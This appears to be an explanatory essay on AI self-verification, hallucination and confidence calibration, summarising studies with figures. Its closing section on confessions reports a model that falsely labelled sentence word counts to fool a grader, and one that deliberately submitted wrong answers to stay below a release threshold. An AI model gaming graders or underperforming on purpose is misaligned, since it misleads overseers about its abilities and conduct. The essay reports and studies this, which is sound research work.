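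Repeating the check five times and feeding each verdict back to the model did little good. Depending on the dataset, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at first ended up right, while at least two thirds ended up both wrong and accepted. Asking a narrower question did help. When a fresh attempt gave a different diagnosis from the model's answer, the researchers had the model work out what visible detail would distinguish the two, then look for that detail without seeing either diagnosis. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. As with Roxanne's dipstick, the observation could contradict the answer.

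Larger models have similar trouble with hard mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, whichever model had written it. Training can help, at least in small models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on verification.

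A model that accepts its own errors more readily than other models' errors may also stop revising too early, and showing it a better answer may not help.

### A stronger model as the checker

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, compared self-checking directly with checking by another model. Small open models answered each mathematics or science problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a checker saw one solution for each answer, without the number of votes, and looked for flaws. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with simply taking the most common answer:

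| Problems | The same model checks | A stronger model checks |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −3.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Competition mathematics | −2.3 points | +5.9 points |
| Engineering entrance exam | −2.2 points | +3.5 points |

Both columns used the same instructions and candidate answers. Some of the problems were altered versions written by another language model, and the researchers kept only those that the stronger checker had solved. This selection could have favored the stronger checker, but it still gained between 2.8 and 6.7 points on the original problems alone.

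Self-checking did harm because the most common answer is already fairly good evidence, and a weak verdict should not override it. Suppose an answer with three of the four votes is right 75% of the time, and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time. Their odds of being right are 3 to 1 and 1 to 4. To justify choosing the second, the checker must be more than 12 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. For the checker in the earlier arithmetic, that ratio is only 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, which is high enough for filtering answers but too low to overturn that vote.

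This is good evidence that a weak model benefits from a stronger one, but it is less encouraging for the strongest model available, which has no stronger model to ask.

### Tests and searches

An outside check brings in information that the model didn't produce. A program passes or fails a test, and a web page lists Canberra as Australia's capital, regardless of the model's answer. A failed test often also shows where the fault is, which models have trouble finding. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models could repair an error once given its location but could not find it themselves. It adds that where self-correction has succeeded, the signal has typically come from outside the model.

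In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), automatic checks on a model's reasoning while it was still working took only about 22 to 25 milliseconds each. Accuracy improved among the answers they flagged. But the checks could only cover steps that the model had written in a checkable form, and most of the overhead came from the model revising its reasoning afterwards.

An outside check is only as independent as its source. If a model misunderstands what a program should do and also writes its tests, the program may pass them all and still be wrong. Ten web pages that copied their figures from one atlas count as one source. Even good tests cover only some of the possible inputs. The model also has to read the result correctly, and it may look harder for mistakes in a page that disagrees with it than in one that agrees.

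### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematics has the strictest outside checks. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, an author writes a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether the author is a mathematician or a language model, how confident the author is, or how many attempts failed first. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so readers can see whether someone has added an extra one. Trust in the axioms and the kernel has to come from elsewhere, as Gödel's theorem would suggest, but people have good reason to examine them closely because thousands of proofs rely on them.

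What the kernel cannot check is whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Take the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One way to write it is:

- For every number n, there is a number p such that p > n *and* both p and p + 2 are prime.

A small slip gives:

- For every number n, there is a number p such that *if* p > n, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

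The second statement can be proved in one line by choosing p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than n, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole conditional true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it has nothing to do with twin primes.

Definitions cause similar trouble. In Lean, a − b is 0 when a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and b is larger than a. An author who forgets this may prove something different from what the formula seems to mean.

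The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can check it far more easily. One good test is to try to derive from it something that should follow from the English. The first version above implies that there is a pair of twin primes beyond a million, but the second does not. Asking the model that wrote the formal statement whether it matches the English is less useful, because a model that misread the English once may misread it the same way again.

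Most answers to the questions people ask chatbots have no formal proof. Lean could prove that Canberra is the capital of Australia only from axioms that state or imply it, and someone would have to take those axioms from a source such as an atlas.

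## Why do models claim certainty, and can training change it?

A chatbot that can't check an atlas could still say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Part of the cause is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

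### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once.

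1. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of statements seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. Here that is 20%.
2. A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. So it can't just repeat the 1,000 statements it has seen. About 20% of the birthday statements it generates have to be new.
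3. It has no information about birthdays that the training text leaves out. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the new statements are false.

The share of false statements is therefore at least about 20%, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small.

"Calibrated" here refers to how often a model generates a statement, rather than the usual sense of how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday could be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but it would imitate its training text poorly. Kalai and Vempala therefore say that their result does not make false statements inevitable. The theorem also doesn't explain errors about facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of published articles, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Models have often invented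 article titles, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation.

### Generating and classifying

Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to errors of every kind by turning a language model into a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the classifier's test consists of valid statements from real text, and the other half of plausible errors picked at random. If there are |E| possible errors and |V| valid statements, the classifier accepts a statement when the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|. Then

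generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text. An example shows why:

1. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what it generates.
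2. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up 30% of real text. If δ is zero, the model generates statements below the threshold 30% of the time. Hardly any of these can be valid, because each has a tiny probability and valid statements are far rarer than errors. So nearly all of them are errors.
3. The model therefore generates errors about 40% of the time or more. The classifier's error rate over both halves of the test is 20%.

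After the first stage of training, δ is usually small, because if the model generated likely statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would make it a better predictor.

A classifier can hardly do better than guess about a birthday that the training text never mentions. Its error rate is close to 50%, which puts the generation error rate close to 100%. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, reliably answers correctly.

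None of this explains why a model states guesses as confidently as facts after further training to be helpful. Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers score models on tests.

### Tests that reward guessing

On most benchmarks, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so guessing is always the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below a fair answer that contains false statements.

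OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below follow from its figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 3 points | −56 | −201 |

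Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model but got only 2 more right. It therefore had higher accuracy, but deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would have reversed the ranking. The newer model wasn't reliable either, since more than half of its answers were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues would keep the existing benchmarks but add a confidence threshold t to the instructions. A right answer would still score 1 point and "I don't know" 0, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would raise the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and an answer given with 0.75 confidence has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

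| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0 |

This rewards a model for abstaining at the right time, but doing so requires an accurate estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. A model with 95% confidence in everything would answer every question at all four thresholds. The paper argues against current marking on the basis of incentives, and it includes no experiment in which changing the marking made a model claim less certainty.

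### Reward models prefer confident answers

Many developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give answers higher scores just for expressing confidence. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a random low confidence score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad.

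Leng and colleagues also compared the confidence that language models stated before and after training on preferences. The scores were spread out before training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. The human comparisons used to train reward models rarely include numerical confidence scores, so people probably didn't directly teach the reward models to prefer "9 out of 10" to "2 out of 10". The reward models may have generalised from people's liking for confident prose, but the experiment doesn't test this.

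One proposed fix retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error of a Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Another fix leaves the reward model alone and changes an answer's score r to

r + 2(r − average score)(s − 0.5),

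where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence then pays if the answer is better than average and costs points if it is worse. But for any given answer, the new score rises or falls in a straight line with s, so the best choice is always 100% or 0% and never 70%. An answer can also score above average because it is well written, whether or not it is true.

### A reward for calibration

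When questions have known answers, developers can do without human preferences and reward a model for being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for calibration. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q. Its reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. The term subtracted is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so if the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

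p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

The best q is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The log score is also proper, but it would not work here. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

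Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs that the model needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| Further training | Right | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
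| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model would get the figures in the middle row by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. It would be right 63% of the time, so its calibration error would be 0.37, and its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This evidence that right-or-wrong marking leaves a model overconfident is more direct than the survey of benchmarks.

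The drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates the improvement. A model that was right 62% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 62% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence only slightly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics problems, a model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for one trained only for correctness.

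### Models that never say "30%"

This kind of training, reinforcement learning, makes the better-rewarded of a model's own answers more likely and the others less likely, so it can hardly teach a model to say "30%" if the model never says it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three current open models start out giving a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and that their wrong answers cluster at the same high values as their right ones.

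In a simplified model of the training, the push towards stating a given confidence value is π(u − J), where π is the probability that the model states that value, u is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the model's average expected reward. If the model states "30%" once in a thousand times, the push towards "30%" is at most a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst expected rewards.

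When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise during training. The model had mostly replaced some high confidence values with others. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. On benchmarks, however, its average AUROC was higher than the original model's, at 0.82 instead of 0.72 on mathematics and 0.69 instead of 0.66 on other subjects.

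Their remedy is to show the model examples of varied confidence before reinforcement learning starts. For each question, they collect 50 of the model's answers and give each one a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones. This extra stage lowered ECE after reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. Accuracy did not suffer, but on unfamiliar subjects the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 18 percentage points.

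Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, accidentally showed how much low-confidence training examples matter. The preregistered plan was to sample ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and train the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching it falsehoods, Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to say "95%" regardless of the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

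In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.50. The successful version gave almost no confidence levels other than 5% and 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%, so it was still considerably overconfident at the higher level. Its overall accuracy was again about 50%. The result needs replication because Cacioli chose the change after seeing the first attempt fail.

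Despite the paper's title, the targets depended on correctness as well as consistency. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a question ten times, that question got a target of 5%. Setting that target required the answer key.

### Accuracy or consistency?

An answer key is available only for the training questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model relies on for other questions. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

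They then compared the predictions with the models' consistency, which is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy on this question is 0.01.

On medical questions, the trained predictions of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high predictions for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical ones came from different specialities. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions again matched consistency more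 closely than accuracy. Across nearly 40,000 test questions, predictions tended to be closer to consistency the further a question was from the training data.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to detect how concentrated their own probabilities are, which works on any subject. They suggest that the models also learn how well they do on particular topics, much as an outside observer could from their test results. If that is right, "I'm certain" in a trained model's answer about an unfamiliar subject mostly means that the model would give the same answer again. This helps catch guesses, but it misses errors that the model would confidently repeat.

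The study used only multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and larger models may learn more. The versions trained to predict could no longer answer questions, so their predictions were about the original model.

### Solve it or pass it on

When one model both answers questions and judges its own ability, training its judgement can make it worse at answering. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured how training affected both skills. Their models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To label the training problems, the researchers had each model try every problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

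Six models trained to imitate the bare labels kept, on average, 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. One of them, OLMo2 7B, kept 2% in mathematics. Training a model to say "I can solve this" may thus make the statement false. With reinforcement learning, the models wrote out a rationale, were rewarded for the right decision, and kept about 100% of their original performance on average.

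Reinforcement learning also usually produced better decisions. Qwen3 4B's decision score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, where one imitation-based method did equally well.

A model can easily learn the right overall level of confidence without learning which problems to be confident about. A version of Qwen3 4B trained to imitate a stronger model's rationales chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, whereas choosing to solve every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time. The version trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8% of its decisions right.

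The labels set a low standard for mathematics. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so "I can solve this" is a much weaker claim than "my answer is right".

### Confessions

All these methods train a model to estimate its chance of success. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report what it did wrong. After the model answers, a further message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it earned by cheating.

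In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even where the number was wrong, to satisfy a grader that counted badly. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word counts. The same weak grader judged both the letter and the confession. During training, the grader became worse at spotting bad answers, while the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

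*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more reward. A false confession might also fool the grader half the time, but in an honest one the model can point to the exact line where it cheated. If the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward than lying.

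Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with limited computation and data.

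Later training made the model more likely to state outright that it had failed. An apparent setback came in a test for deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly to problems the developers ask about but not to those the developers didn't think of.

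Most of the missed confessions happened when the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better at exposing cheating than factual errors. If a model answers "Sydney" because that is what it learned, it will probably report in its confession that it followed the instruction to name Australia's capital.
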